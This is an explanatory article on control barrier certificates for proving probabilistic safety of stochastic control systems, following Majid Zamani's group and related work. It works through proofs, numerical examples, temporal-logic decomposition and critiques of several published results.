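# Majid Zamani's control barrier certificates for stochastic systems

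## What does a control barrier certificate prove?

A control barrier certificate is a mathematical function used to prove that a system under random disturbance, run by a given controller, will stay out of forbidden states with at least a stated probability. Since the late 2010s, Majid Zamani, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, has worked with Pushpak Jagtap, Sadegh Soudjani, Mahathi Anand, Abolfazl Lavaei and others to extend these certificates from avoiding forbidden states to following rules about the order of events, and from single systems to large networks. The work belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses proof instead of testing to establish what a system will do.

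Zamani earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2012 and led a research group at the Technical University of Munich from 2014 until January 2019, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's short biography, *Majid Zamani*. He usually uses self-driving cars as his example. In CU Boulder's *New CS faculty Zamani wants to make self-driving cars safer* (2019), he called the design of their core controllers "rather ad-hoc and error prone" and objected that industry relies on field tests alone to show that the cars are safe. He accepted machine learning for perception, such as telling a pedestrian from a traffic sign, but wanted a proof of safety wherever one was possible. In CU Boulder's *Toward safer self-driving cars*, he argued that even if engineers have solved 98 percent of autonomy, the other 2 percent is a large problem when multiplied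 by the millions of miles that people drive each day.

Zamani said in 2019 that the guarantee holds "given the appropriate modeling assumptions", so he does not promise certainty on the road. A certificate of the kind described below needs a precise mathematical description of the system, which companies often lack. In CU Boulder's *Zamani CAREER award to bridge the gap between industry and academia*, he described firms that have the car or its simulator but no such description.

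### The cost of a grid

The systems in question move in steps. The next state depends on the present state x(k), a control input u(k) and a random disturbance w(k):

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

The disturbances at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution. The state is a list of real numbers, such as the temperatures of several rooms or the position and speed of a car, so there are infinitely many possible states. A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an input based on what it has observed.

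The older way to prove something about such a system is to discretize it. This method divides the state space into cells, treats each cell as a single state of a finite model, computes a controller for that model with standard algorithms, and carries the controller back to the real system with a bound on the error. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 cells per axis, a system with two state variables needs ten thousand cells and a system with six needs a trillion. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Zamani co-wrote, gives this growth as the reason for developing methods that need no grid.

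In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (a conference paper of 2011, with a journal version in 2012), Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake of MIT compared their certificate check with an earlier grid method on a model of heated rooms. They estimated that the grid method would need six to seven hours for seven rooms, while a single run of their check took 17.2 seconds on average. The comparison is rough because they simplified the model, used a computer with far more memory and needed several runs for a complete proof, but these differences do not account for the whole gap.

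### Three conditions on one function

The central paper of Zamani's line of work is by Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, which reached its journal form in 2021. Their method looks for a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state, together with two constants, γ between 0 and 1 and c at least 0, such that:

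- B(x) ≤ γ for every x in the starting set;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the forbidden set;
- for every state x there is an input u with E[B(f(x, u, w)) | x, u] ≤ B(x) + c.

E is the expected value over the random disturbance. B is like the height of a landscape. The system starts on low ground, the unsafe states are at height 1 or above, and from any point the controller can choose an input that keeps the expected climb to at most c.

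The third condition also provides a controller, which applies an input that satisfies the inequality at each state. If the set of inputs is finite, the controller can choose the one with the lowest expected next value of B. It needs to know only the current state. If an engineer has already fixed the controller, its inputs must satisfy the same condition, and the task is verification instead of design.

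If all three conditions hold, the chance of reaching the forbidden set within T steps is at most γ + cT.

### Why the bound holds

The proof turns on a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is the textbook case. B itself need not be one, because it may rise by c per step. But the sum

M(k) = B(x(k)) + c(T − k)

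is. From one step to the next the expected value of B rises by at most c, while c(T − k) falls by exactly c, so the expected value of M cannot rise. M is also never negative up to step T, since neither of its parts is.

We stop the process the first time M reaches 1, or at step T if it hasn't by then. Stopping a supermartingale early cannot raise its expected value, so the expected value of M at the stopping time is at most M(0). At that time, M is at least 1 on runs that reached 1 and at least 0 on all others, so its expected value is at least the probability of reaching 1. That probability is therefore at most M(0) = B(x(0)) + cT, which is at most γ + cT. A visit to the forbidden set at any step up to T makes B, and hence M, at least 1, so the probability of such a visit is also at most γ + cT. Steinhardt and Tedrake give a similar short proof that stops the process when it leaves the safe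 region.

The argument also applies to nonlinear and unstable systems, and the noise can have a distribution of any shape. But the third condition must hold at every state, including states the system will almost never visit, and the function f and the distribution of the noise must be known exactly. The result is an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound may be far above the true probability, and it gives no information once γ + cT reaches 1.

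### One system, two certificates

Take a system with a single state variable, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + 0.1w(k), where w(k) follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Suppose the controller always removes half of the deviation from zero, u = −0.5x. The system in closed loop is then

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.1w(k).

The state starts within 0.1 of zero, the forbidden set is everything at distance 1 or more from zero, and the horizon is T = 10 steps.

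One candidate is B(x) = x². On the starting set, B is at most 0.1² = 0.01, so γ = 0.01, and on the forbidden set it is at least 1. The expected next value of B is 0.25x² + 0.01, because the cross term averages to zero and the noise contributes its variance of 0.01. The expected change is therefore 0.01 − 0.75x², which is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.01. The chance of failure is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11, so the system is safe with probability at least 0.89.

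Now try B(x) = x⁴. On the starting set B is at most 0.0001. Expanding the fourth power, with 1 for the mean of w² and 3 for the mean of w⁴, gives an expected next value of

0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003.

Subtracting x⁴ leaves an expected change of 0.0003 + 0.015x² − 0.9375x⁴. This peaks at x² = 0.008, where it equals 0.00036, so c = 0.00036. The chance of failure is at most 0.0001 + 0.0036 = 0.0037, so the system is safe with probability at least 0.9963.

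For the same system, controller and noise, changing the certificate from x² to x⁴ lowers the proven bound on the chance of failure by a factor of about thirty. With the controller switched off (u = 0), the expected value of x² rises by exactly 0.01 at every step, so x² gives the same bound of 0.11 with or without the controller. The x⁴ bound is lower partly because it takes account of the controller's pull toward zero, which reduces an expected rise that would otherwise be about 0.06 per step near the edge of the safe region. x⁴ is also steeper, so its values in the unsafe region are larger relative to those produced by ordinary noise near zero. Even 0.0037 is far above the true chance of failure, which is below 10⁻¹⁵ when calculated by adding up the normal tail probabilities over the ten steps.

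### From Kushner to Zamani

Jagtap and colleagues take the inequality behind the bound from a theorem in a 1967 book by Harold Kushner, a pioneer of stochastic stability theory. Steinhardt and Tedrake judged Kushner's mathematics more complete than their own, with many worked cases for different kinds of noise. However, Kushner did not provide a general procedure for finding a suitable function.

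Stephen Prajna introduced barrier certificates in his 2005 thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*. The thesis first covered systems without randomness, where the certificate is a function that separates the forbidden set from every path the system can take, and then random systems. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) covered both cases in a journal article. For systems described by polynomials, a computer could now search for the certificate by sum-of-squares optimization, which looks for polynomials that are provably non-negative.

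Prajna's stochastic systems ran in continuous time within a bounded region, and his certificates had to be supermartingales, which is the case c = 0. This stricter condition guarantees that the probability of ever reaching the forbidden set is at most γ, with no time limit. The bound applies to a process that stops moving when it leaves the bounded region, so it doesn't cover what a real system might do afterward.

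A certificate with c = 0 rarely exists when the noise never dies out. With c = 0, the expected value of B cannot rise at any step. Where B is lowest, this requires B to be equally low everywhere the noise can carry the system, because no lower value can offset a higher one. Normally distributed noise can carry the system anywhere, so B would have to be constant and could not separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. In the worked example, no choice of B would help, because the guarantee would be false. At each step the system has at least a tiny, fixed chance of jumping past distance 1, so over an unlimited time it will do so with probability 1.

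Steinhardt and Tedrake therefore allowed c to be greater than 0 and gave up the unlimited horizon. They also replaced polynomials with exponential functions, arguing that faster-growing functions give stronger guarantees. The worked example supports this. The table adds an exponential certificate of their type, scaled to equal 1 at distance 1 from zero.

| Certificate B(x) | γ | c | Bound on failure within 10 steps | Horizon at which the bound reaches 1 |
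|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 99 steps |
| x⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | 0.0037 | about 2,780 steps |
| (exp(25x²) − 1) / (exp(25) − 1) | 3.94 × 10⁻¹² | 5.75 × 10⁻¹² | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps |

The last column shows the effect of a positive c. The bound on the probability of failure grows by c at every step, whatever the system is doing, so it eventually reaches 1 and gives no information. This can take a long time if c is small enough. Steinhardt and Tedrake certified that a pendulum balanced upright, started from a fairly wide range of positions, had less than a one in a thousand chance of tilting more than 30 degrees from vertical within an hour, or 360,000 steps.

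A controller that shrinks B as well as limiting its rise can recover part of the loss. In the example, the expected next value of x² is 0.25x² + 0.01. If the expected next value of B is at most κB(x) + c, with κ below 1 and c no larger than 1 − κ, the bound improves to 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − c)^T, which stays below 1 for any finite horizon. At 100 steps, this proves that the example is safe with probability at least 0.36, whereas γ + cT for the same certificate is at least 1 and proves nothing. Lavaei and colleagues list a bound of this form but caution that for many systems no κ below 1 may exist, so γ + cT is the more general result.

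Zamani's group used the version with c above 0. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) applied it to checking systems without a control input in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. They noted that requiring c = 0 assumes a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point. Their later paper extended the method to choosing the input. Both papers cover only rules that a system must obey over a fixed number of steps, a restriction they defended in the 2018 paper as the more practical case in applications such as robot motion planning.

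## How does the method handle rules about the order of events?

A single certificate handles one kind of rule, that a system starting in one region must not reach another. Many requirements instead concern the order of events. In their 2021 paper, Jagtap and colleagues break such a requirement into tasks that single certificates can handle, then combine the resulting bounds. They took the idea of using certificates together with automata from earlier work on systems without randomness.

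In their running example, the state is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, which moves according to

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) − 0.01x₂(k)² + 0.5w₁(k)

x₂(k+1) = −0.01x₁(k)x₂(k) + u(k) + 0.5w₂(k).

The disturbances w₁ and w₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and the input u can be any real number. The regions X0, X1 and X2 are discs around (−5, 0), (5, 5) and (4, −3), and X3 is the rest of the plane. A run that starts in X0 may visit at most one of X1 and X2. A run that starts in X2 must never enter X1. A fixed forbidden set cannot express the first rule, because X1 becomes forbidden only after a visit to X2, and X2 only after a visit to X1.

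### From a rule to an automaton

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTL_F) is a formal language for rules of this kind. A trace is the list of regions that a run visits, one label per step. Formulas combine the labels p0 to p3 with "not", "and" and "or", and with four operators about time: next, eventually, always and until. With □ for "always", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the example rule reads

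(p0 ∧ (□¬p1 ∨ □¬p2)) ∨ (p2 ∧ □¬p1).

Each half of the formula also fixes where a run must start, so a run that starts in X1 or X3 breaks the rule at once.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states. It reads a trace one label at a time, uses each label to determine its next state, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Every LTL_F formula has an equivalent automaton, which standard programs such as SPOT and MONA can build.

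The method uses the automaton of the rule's negation, which accepts exactly the traces that break the rule. The engineer wants a lower limit on the chance of obeying the rule, but a certificate gives an upper limit on the chance of reaching a set. The method therefore uses certificates to find an upper limit on the chance of a violation, then subtracts it from 1 to get the lower limit.

For the example, the automaton of the negation has five states:

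- q0: the automaton has read nothing yet.
- q1: the run started in X0 and has visited neither X1 nor X2.
- q2: the run started in X0 and has visited X1 but not X2.
- q4: the run has visited X2 but not X1.
- q3: the run has broken the rule. This is the only accepting state.

States q1, q2 and q4 also have self-loops, which let the automaton stay in the same state while the run passes through regions that don't move it to another state.

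### From paths to tasks

The method next lists every path from q0 to q3, leaving out the self-loops. Each path is one way to break the rule. The method then cuts each path into overlapping triples of states. The two moves in a triple have two labels, which define the task of starting in the first label's region and reaching the second's. For traces of N = 5 states, the example gives the following.

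| Path | What the run does | Tasks | Steps allowed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0, q3 | starts in X1 or X3 | none, since the run breaks the rule at the start | – |
| q0, q1, q2, q3 | X0, then X1, then X2 | X0 to X1; X1 to X2 | 3 |
| q0, q1, q4, q3 | X0, then X2, then X1 | X0 to X2; X2 to X1 | 3 |
| q0, q4, q3 | X2, then X1 | X2 to X1 | 4 |

The horizons in the last column come from counting the automaton's moves. A trace of N states produces N moves. A path with |q| states uses |q| − 1 of them, which leaves N + 1 − |q| for self-loops. At most, all of these self-loops occur at the middle state of one triple, and the move out of that state brings the horizon to N + 2 − |q| steps. If the middle state has no self-loop, the automaton must leave it at the next step, so the horizon is 1.

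Each task would normally get its own certificate and controller, but this causes a conflict at q1. From q1, the run could break the rule through X1 or X2, and the system cannot apply two inputs at once. Jagtap and colleagues therefore merge tasks that leave the same automaton state after arriving from the same previous state. The two tasks from X0 become one, "from X0, reach X1 or X2", with a shared certificate and controller.

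The complete policy runs an automaton alongside the system and switches between these controllers when the automaton changes state. In the example, one controller keeps the run away from both discs until it enters one. If it enters X1, a second controller keeps it from X2, and if it enters X2, a third keeps it from X1. The choice of input depends on the past only through the automaton's state.

The number of triples is at most the cube of the number of automaton states, so the five states here give at most 125. The example needs only three different certificates, because the task from X2 to X1 occurs on two paths. Long formulas can still be a problem, since in the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the number of operations.

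### Multiplying and adding the bounds

A certificate bounds the chance of completing its task within T steps by γ + cT. To bound the chance of breaking the rule, the method multiplies these bounds along each path and adds the products over all paths that begin in the same region:

P(rule broken) ≤ Σ over paths of Π over tasks on the path of (γ + cT).

Multiplying the bounds does not require the tasks to be independent. On the path from X0 through X1 to X2, the chance of reaching X2 from any state in X1 in the allotted time is at most the second bound, because the second certificate's γ is the highest value of B anywhere in X1. This is true whatever the run did before, because the disturbances at different steps are independent, so the future depends only on the present state and the current controller. The chance of completing both tasks is therefore at most the first bound times the second.

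Jagtap and colleagues give bounds of 4.883 × 10⁻⁴ for the merged task from X0, 0.002 for X1 to X2 and 9.766 × 10⁻⁴ for X2 to X1. For a start in X0, the two paths combine to

4.883 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.002 + 4.883 × 10⁻⁴ × 9.766 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.45 × 10⁻⁶.

If the system starts in X2, there is one path with one task, so the bound is 9.766 × 10⁻⁴. If it starts in X1 or X3, the bound is 1.

These numbers illustrate how the bounds combine, but they have not been established as probabilities. The paper lists c = 0 for every task, which cannot be exact because the noise never dies out and no input can cancel a disturbance that arrives after it. The example is also easy when the system starts in X0, because the chance of reaching either disc within three steps is below 10⁻¹¹ under any controller. x₁ would have to increase by at least 6 in that time, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 per step and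 the other term can only decrease x₁.

The total is loose because of how each path's probability is estimated, not because the paths are added, since each violating run follows exactly one path. The merged certificate bounds the chance of reaching X1 or X2, and the sum counts that whole chance for both paths, although a run enters only one of the discs first. Counting it once, with the larger of the two second factors, would lower the total from 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ to about 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. Each task on a path is also allowed all the spare steps, so the two tasks from X0 have three steps each when the whole run has only four. The calculation also uses the worst entry point into each next region.

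Jagtap and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the first problem. Once the search has produced a controller, the engineer can hold it fixed and compute a separate certificate for each of the merged tasks. The conflict between controllers no longer arises, and each path gets its own first factor, which is usually smaller.

### What changed between 2018 and 2021

The 2018 paper by Jagtap and colleagues already contained the automaton, the triples and the sum of products. It did not merge tasks or switch policies, because there was no controller to choose. It covered only the "safe" part of LTL_F, in which "not" may appear only directly before a label and the only time operators are "next" and "always". The 2021 paper added the controllers and stated its theorem for all of LTL_F.

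It also began to report a separate bound for each starting region. For nearly the same example, the 2018 paper added up all the paths:

0.00586 + 0.00232 × 0.00449 + 0.00391 × 0.00488 = 0.00589.

The first term applies to runs that start in X2, and the other two apply to runs that start in X0. Under the 2021 grouping, the same figures would give about 0.00003 for a start in X0, roughly 1/200 of the combined number.

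The 2018 figures cannot hold for the regions as printed, so they only illustrate how the calculation works. The printed X1 and X2 share an edge, where B would have to be both at most γ and at least 1. From a state in X2 beside that edge, noise can move the system into X1 at the next step with a probability of almost one half. In the example's 50,000 simulated runs, the estimated probability of obeying the rule was between 0.9959 and 0.9979, but a simulation tests only the starting states it samples.

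A second example in the paper has a similar flaw. Ten connected rooms that all start in one of two ranges, 18 to 19.75 °C or 20.25 to 22 °C, must never all be in the other range at the same time. The paper reports a probability of at least 0.9820 from two quadratic certificates. When all ten temperatures are equal, a quadratic certificate is a parabola in that one temperature. A non-negative parabola that is at most γ from 18 to 19.75 can be at most about 2.5γ at 20.25, where it has to reach 1. So γ must be at least 0.4, and such a certificate cannot prove a probability above 0.6. The general theorem does not depend on either example, but neither is good evidence of how well the method performs.

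*Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Jagtap and Zamani, 2019) applies the same decomposition and example rule to random systems that run in continuous time and switch between several modes. It drops the operator "next", which has no meaning in continuous time. One certificate shared by all modes covers any pattern of switching, and a set of certificates covers some kinds of random switching. Like the 2018 paper, this one checks a given system over a finite horizon and does not design a controller.

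### Which rules get a useful bound

If the search finds no certificate for a task, the method uses the trivial bound of 1 for that task, so the product for a path depends only on the path's other tasks. Every path needs a certificate for at least one of its tasks, because a single path with none makes the total at least 1, which gives no guarantee.

Some tasks can never have a barrier certificate. For example, if a rule forbids a second visit to region A, one of its tasks is "from A, reach A", and a certificate for that task would have to be both low and high on the same set. Regions that touch cause the same difficulty for any continuous certificate B.

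The method has a deeper limitation with rules that require something to happen. The negation of "eventually reach B" is "never reach B within the horizon". Its automaton enters an accepting state at the first label outside B and stays there until the run reaches B. This path has only two states, so it contains no triple, and the bound on the probability of violation is 1. An upper bound on the chance of reaching a region does not help when the violation is a failure to reach one. For a rule such as "after any visit to A, eventually reach B", the method can give a useful bound only by keeping the system out of A. The 2021 theorem covers all of LTL_F, but the rules in the paper's three examples require only that the system avoid regions after a permitted start.

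### Rules for infinite runs

Some rules make sense only for runs that never end, such as "return to the charging station again and again" or "eventually leave region A for good". Researchers call the standard class of such rules ω-regular. The bound γ + cT cannot cover them when c is positive, because it reaches 1 as T grows.

These rules also use a different kind of automaton, the Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A system obeys a rule if it passes through the accepting states of the automaton for the rule's negation only finitely many times. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Closure Certificates*, point out that the triples prove something much stronger, that the system never reaches those states. The triples therefore cannot show that a system obeys the rule if it passes through an accepting state twice and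 then never again. Unrolling the automaton once, so that paths can go around a loop, may produce new triples, but the paper proves that unrolling it further does not.

Their alternative is a function T(x, y) of two states, which must be at least 0 whenever the system can get from x to y. For a system with next state f(x), a closure certificate for "visit region A only finitely often" must satisfy three conditions:

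- T(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- if T(f(x), y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0;
- for a starting state x₀ and states y and z in A, if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ, for some fixed ξ > 0.

The first two conditions make T non-negative for every pair in which the second state is reachable from the first. The third makes T(x₀, ·) fall by at least ξ from each visit to A to the next. T is bounded and cannot fall below 0 along a run, so a run can visit A only finitely many times. For a general rule, the same conditions apply to the system combined with the Büchi automaton of the rule's negation, with the automaton's accepting states in place of A.

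Murali and colleagues prove that if the triples verify a rule for a system without randomness, some closure certificate does too. A closure certificate can also be a simpler function than a barrier certificate for the same system. In one of their examples, every state jumps straight to 0, the starting states are 1, 3 and 5, and the forbidden states are 2 and 4. A polynomial barrier certificate must change sign between each consecutive pair of states from 1 to 5, so its degree must be at least 4, while the linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate.

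The drawback is that T has twice as many variables, since it depends on pairs of states. For a model of two heated rooms, the search took about an hour and a half. It proved that both rooms eventually stay above 26 °C if they start between 21 and 24 °C.

Closure certificates do not cover random systems. Their conditions contain no expected value and yield no probability. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) extends the approach from checking a system to designing its controller, but has the same limitation. For random systems, the paper points to Streett supermartingales, a technique by other researchers that combines supermartingales with rules about infinite runs.

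Two 2026 papers by Oumer, Murali and Zamani replace the single function with several. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* uses one function to cover what the system can reach in one step, a second for two steps, and so on until the functions together cover everything reachable. *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* lets each function depend on a weighted combination of the others. If A is a union of several regions, a different function can then prove for each region that the system stops visiting it.

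Vector certificates can succeed with lower-degree polynomials. For a model of three coupled oscillators, the search for a single closure certificate failed up to degree 4, and higher degrees exceeded the computer's memory. A search using two functions of degree 3 succeeded in 391 seconds. A second type of vector certificate, defined on single states instead of pairs of states, took 50 seconds on the same problem. Oumer and colleagues had to choose the weights by hand before each search, and they left finding them automatically to future work. Vector certificates also apply only to systems without a random disturbance.

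## How are certificates found, and how tight are their guarantees?

Each condition on a certificate is an inequality that must hold at infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check it one state at a time. Jagtap and colleagues give two ways to search for a certificate, one for inputs that vary continuously, such as a valve position, and one for inputs chosen from a short list of settings. Both methods can fail to find a certificate even when one exists.

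### Searching with sums of squares

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1. Testing whether an arbitrary polynomial is non-negative is hard, but finding a sum of squares is a convex problem for which standard solvers exist. However, some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss valid certificates.

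The method needs polynomial dynamics and regions described by polynomial inequalities. A disc of radius r around the origin, for instance, is the set where r² − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0. Let g₀ ≥ 0 describe the starting set, g₁ ≥ 0 the forbidden set and g ≥ 0 the set of all states. The engineer chooses a degree for B. For a system whose controller is already fixed, the solver then looks for coefficients that make each of these expressions a sum of squares:

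- γ − B(x) − λ₀(x)g₀(x);
- B(x) − 1 − λ₁(x)g₁(x);
- B(x) + c − E[B(f(x, w))] − λ(x)g(x).

The multipliers λ₀, λ₁ and λ are also unknown sums of squares. Inside the starting set, λ₀ and g₀ are both non-negative, so the first expression forces B to be at most γ. Outside it, g₀ is negative and the product λ₀g₀ relaxes the requirement. The other two multipliers work the same way. The expected value in the third expression is a polynomial whose coefficients depend on averages such as the means of w² and w⁴. With λ = 0, the third expression for the certificate x² in the first worked example is 0.75x², which is a square.

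Jagtap and colleagues lower γ and c by bisection. They hold γ fixed and search for the smallest c for which the solver succeeds, then hold that c fixed and do the same for γ. They start with c because the bound multiplies it by the number of steps, T. With a fixed controller, both constants enter linearly, so a solver can also minimize γ + cT directly.

At a fixed degree, the problem grows far more slowly with the number of variables than a grid does. A polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients in four variables and 1,001 in ten. Higher degrees take much more computation, however, because a polynomial of degree 16 has 4,845 coefficients in four variables.

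### The problem with Lemma 5.6

Designing the controller at the same time is harder. The expected next value of B then multiplies the unknown coefficients of B by those of the controller, and the problem is no longer convex. Lemma 5.6 of the paper by Jagtap and colleagues tries to avoid this by treating the input u as an extra variable and putting the unknown controller λᵤ(x) in a separate term. For a single input, the lemma requires the following expression to be a sum of squares in x and u:

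B(x) + c − E[B(f(x, u, w))] − (u − λᵤ(x)) − λ(x, u)g(x).

Setting u = λᵤ(x) makes the bracket zero and leaves the condition a certificate needs. But a sum of squares must be non-negative for every u, and the lemma, as printed in the preprint, has no term for input limits. If inputs are unlimited, the lemma's condition has no solution. At any state in the state set, the expected value and λg are at least 0, so the expression is at most B(x) + c + λᵤ(x) − u, which is negative for large enough u. The paper's running example allows any real input, so its controllers cannot have come from the lemma in this form.

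The remedy is to subtract one more term, the product of a multiplier and a polynomial that describes the allowed inputs. Anand, Lavaei and Zamani include such a term in their 2022 paper on networks. The computed input λᵤ(x) must also lie in the allowed range, but the lemma does not guarantee this.

Even with input limits, the expression constrains inputs that the controller would never choose. At a starting state, where B is at most γ, it implies that u − λᵤ(x) ≤ γ + c for every allowed u. If γ and c are small and the input runs from 0 to 1, the controller must therefore start with an input close to 1. Rescaling the input can loosen this restriction.

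The probability bound is unaffected, because any B that meets the three original conditions is valid, however it was found. A common alternative is to find B for a fixed controller, then improve the controller with B fixed, and repeat (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*).

### Searching by counterexample

Counterexample-guided synthesis (CEGIS) handles a finite set of inputs and does not need polynomial dynamics. It works as follows:

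1. The engineer writes B as a weighted sum of simple terms such as 1, x and x², fixes γ and c, and picks some sample states.
2. A solver looks for weights that satisfy the conditions at the samples. At a known state, each condition is linear in the weights, except that the third need hold for only one of the inputs.
3. A second program searches the whole state set for a state where the candidate fails. If there is none, the candidate is a certificate. Otherwise the failing state joins the samples and the loop returns to step 2.

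If no weights fit the samples, no certificate of the chosen form exists for those values of γ and c. The loop can also run forever, so users have to limit the number of rounds.

Step 3 can miss a failing state because a numerical optimizer can settle on a local optimum. Jagtap and colleagues recommend a final check with a rigorous interval solver, but they do not report one for their tests. CEGIS checks B only on a bounded set of states, and normally distributed noise can carry a system out of any such set.

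### A heated room and a car

In the first test, a room's temperature starts between 21 and 22 °C and must stay between 20 and 23 °C. A run has 50 states five minutes apart, so it lasts about four hours. The heater valve has three settings (closed, half open and open) in one version and can take any position in the other. In the second test, a car travels at 10 metres per second for four seconds, or 400 steps, and must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. Its state consists of two position coordinates, the steering angle and the heading.

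| Test | Search | γ | c | Printed safety bound | Bound from γ and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, three settings | CEGIS, about 4 minutes | 0.008313 | 0.0003125 | 0.9766 | 0.976 |
| Room, continuous valve | Sum of squares | 0.015625 | 0.00125 | 0.9281 | 0.923 |
| Car, three steering rates | CEGIS, about 30 hours | 0.03125 | 0.00025 | 0.8688 | 0.869 |

The printed bound for the continuous valve matches a run of 45 steps instead of 49.

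Jagtap and colleagues compared the room results with those of FAUST², a grid-based tool. In seven minutes, FAUST² found a policy whose chance of failure is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. In this one-dimensional example, that bound is about 150,000 times tighter than the best certificate's bound of about 0.024, which took a similar amount of time to find. FAUST² has the advantage that its policy can change over time, while each certificate's policy depends only on the temperature.

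They also used FAUST² to check the continuous-valve policy, which gave a failure probability between 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. That would make the certificate's bound more than 100 times too high, but the printed policy is inconsistent with both the FAUST² range and the bound. Between 20 and 23 °C, it keeps the valve about half open, and the room drifts toward 22.4 °C. Starting at 22 °C, the room has about a 2 percent chance of being above 23 °C at step 49 alone. An approximate calculation gives a 9 percent chance of crossing 23 °C at some point in the run, which is more than the certificate allows. The policy also violates Lemma 5.6 with input limits added, because a half-open valve is 0.5 away from full power and γ + c is about 0.017. The continuous-valve result is therefore poor evidence for the sum-of-squares search.

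The car is a better case for doing without a grid, because FAUST² could not produce a bound in four dimensions. In 100,000 simulated runs, the estimated probability of staying in the lane was between 0.9202 and 0.9630, which is consistent with the certified lower bound of 0.8688. But the certificate printed in the preprint does not satisfy the required conditions. When the car is at the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead, B should be at most γ, which is 0.031, but it is about 0.059. At 2 metres from the centre, B should be at least 1, but it is about 0.31. The formula or the regions must contain an error, so a reader cannot confirm the bound from the paper.

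### Why the bounds are loose

In principle, dynamic programming gives the lowest achievable probability of failure from each starting state by working backward from the last step. At the last step, the probability is 1 in the forbidden set and 0 elsewhere. One step earlier, it is still 1 in the forbidden set, and at any other state it is the expected value of the last-step probability at the next state, under the input that minimizes this value. The method repeats this calculation for each earlier step, but each round requires a calculation at infinitely many states.

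Laurenti and Lahijanian show that grids and certificates both approximate this calculation from above. A grid method stores one number per cell, the worst value anywhere in it. As the cells shrink, the result converges to the true probability.

Certificates have no such guarantee, for two reasons. B replaces the exact function that is 1 in the forbidden set and 0 elsewhere, so it overstates the risk wherever it is positive in the safe region. The bound also adds the worst-case rise c at every step, whatever state the system is in. Making B equal to the exact function does not help, because a state at the edge of the safe region can have a nearly 50% chance of leaving at the next step. In that case c would be about 0.5, and the bound would be useless after two steps.

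Laurenti and Lahijanian tested both approaches on a state that changes only through Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The state starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay within 1 of zero for ten steps.

| Method | Proven probability of safety |
|---|---|
| Polynomial certificate, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
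| Neural-network certificate | 0.802 |
| Grid with 20 cells | 0.751 |
| Grid with 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True probability | 0.9884 |

The reported guarantee of only 0.001 for degree 2 must be a failure of the numerical search, because x², with γ = 0.0625 and c = 0.01 here, already guarantees 0.8375. Going from x² to degree 16 raises the guarantee by only about 0.001, whereas x⁴ was far better than x² in the earlier example, where a controller pulled the state toward zero. The coarse grid did worse than most of the certificates, so a grid is tighter only if an engineer can compute with enough cells.

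Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, tighten the guarantee for certificates whose expected next value is at most κB + c, with κ below 1 and c smaller than 1 − κ. Older proofs have to replace κ with the larger number 1 − c in this case, because their requirement on forbidden states is stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues keep the original κ as long as B is large enough on those states for the final bound to be at least 1 there.

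The gain is small once an engineer has tuned κ. In one example, the true chance of failure is 0.2321, and the best bound fell only from 0.5903 to 0.5891. In another, a random walk over 20 steps, the bound stayed at 0.19, while the true chance is roughly 0.04. So most of the looseness must come from something other than the forbidden states.

### Newer certificates

One response is to let the certificate change over time. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a separate function for each number of steps remaining, each with its own permitted rise. The bound is γ plus the sum of these rises. Each function can stay close to the exact dynamic-programming solution for its own step, so low-degree polynomials may be enough.

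For an unstable system with one state variable, they report a safety bound of 0.97 over ten steps, computed in 0.14 seconds with polynomials of degree 4. A single certificate of degree 30 gave 0.87 in 144 seconds, and a time-varying method that Oumer, Murali and Zamani proposed in 2025 gave 0.74. For a car model with four state variables, their method gave 0.87, compared with 0.12 for a single certificate, and each search took 12 to 14 minutes.

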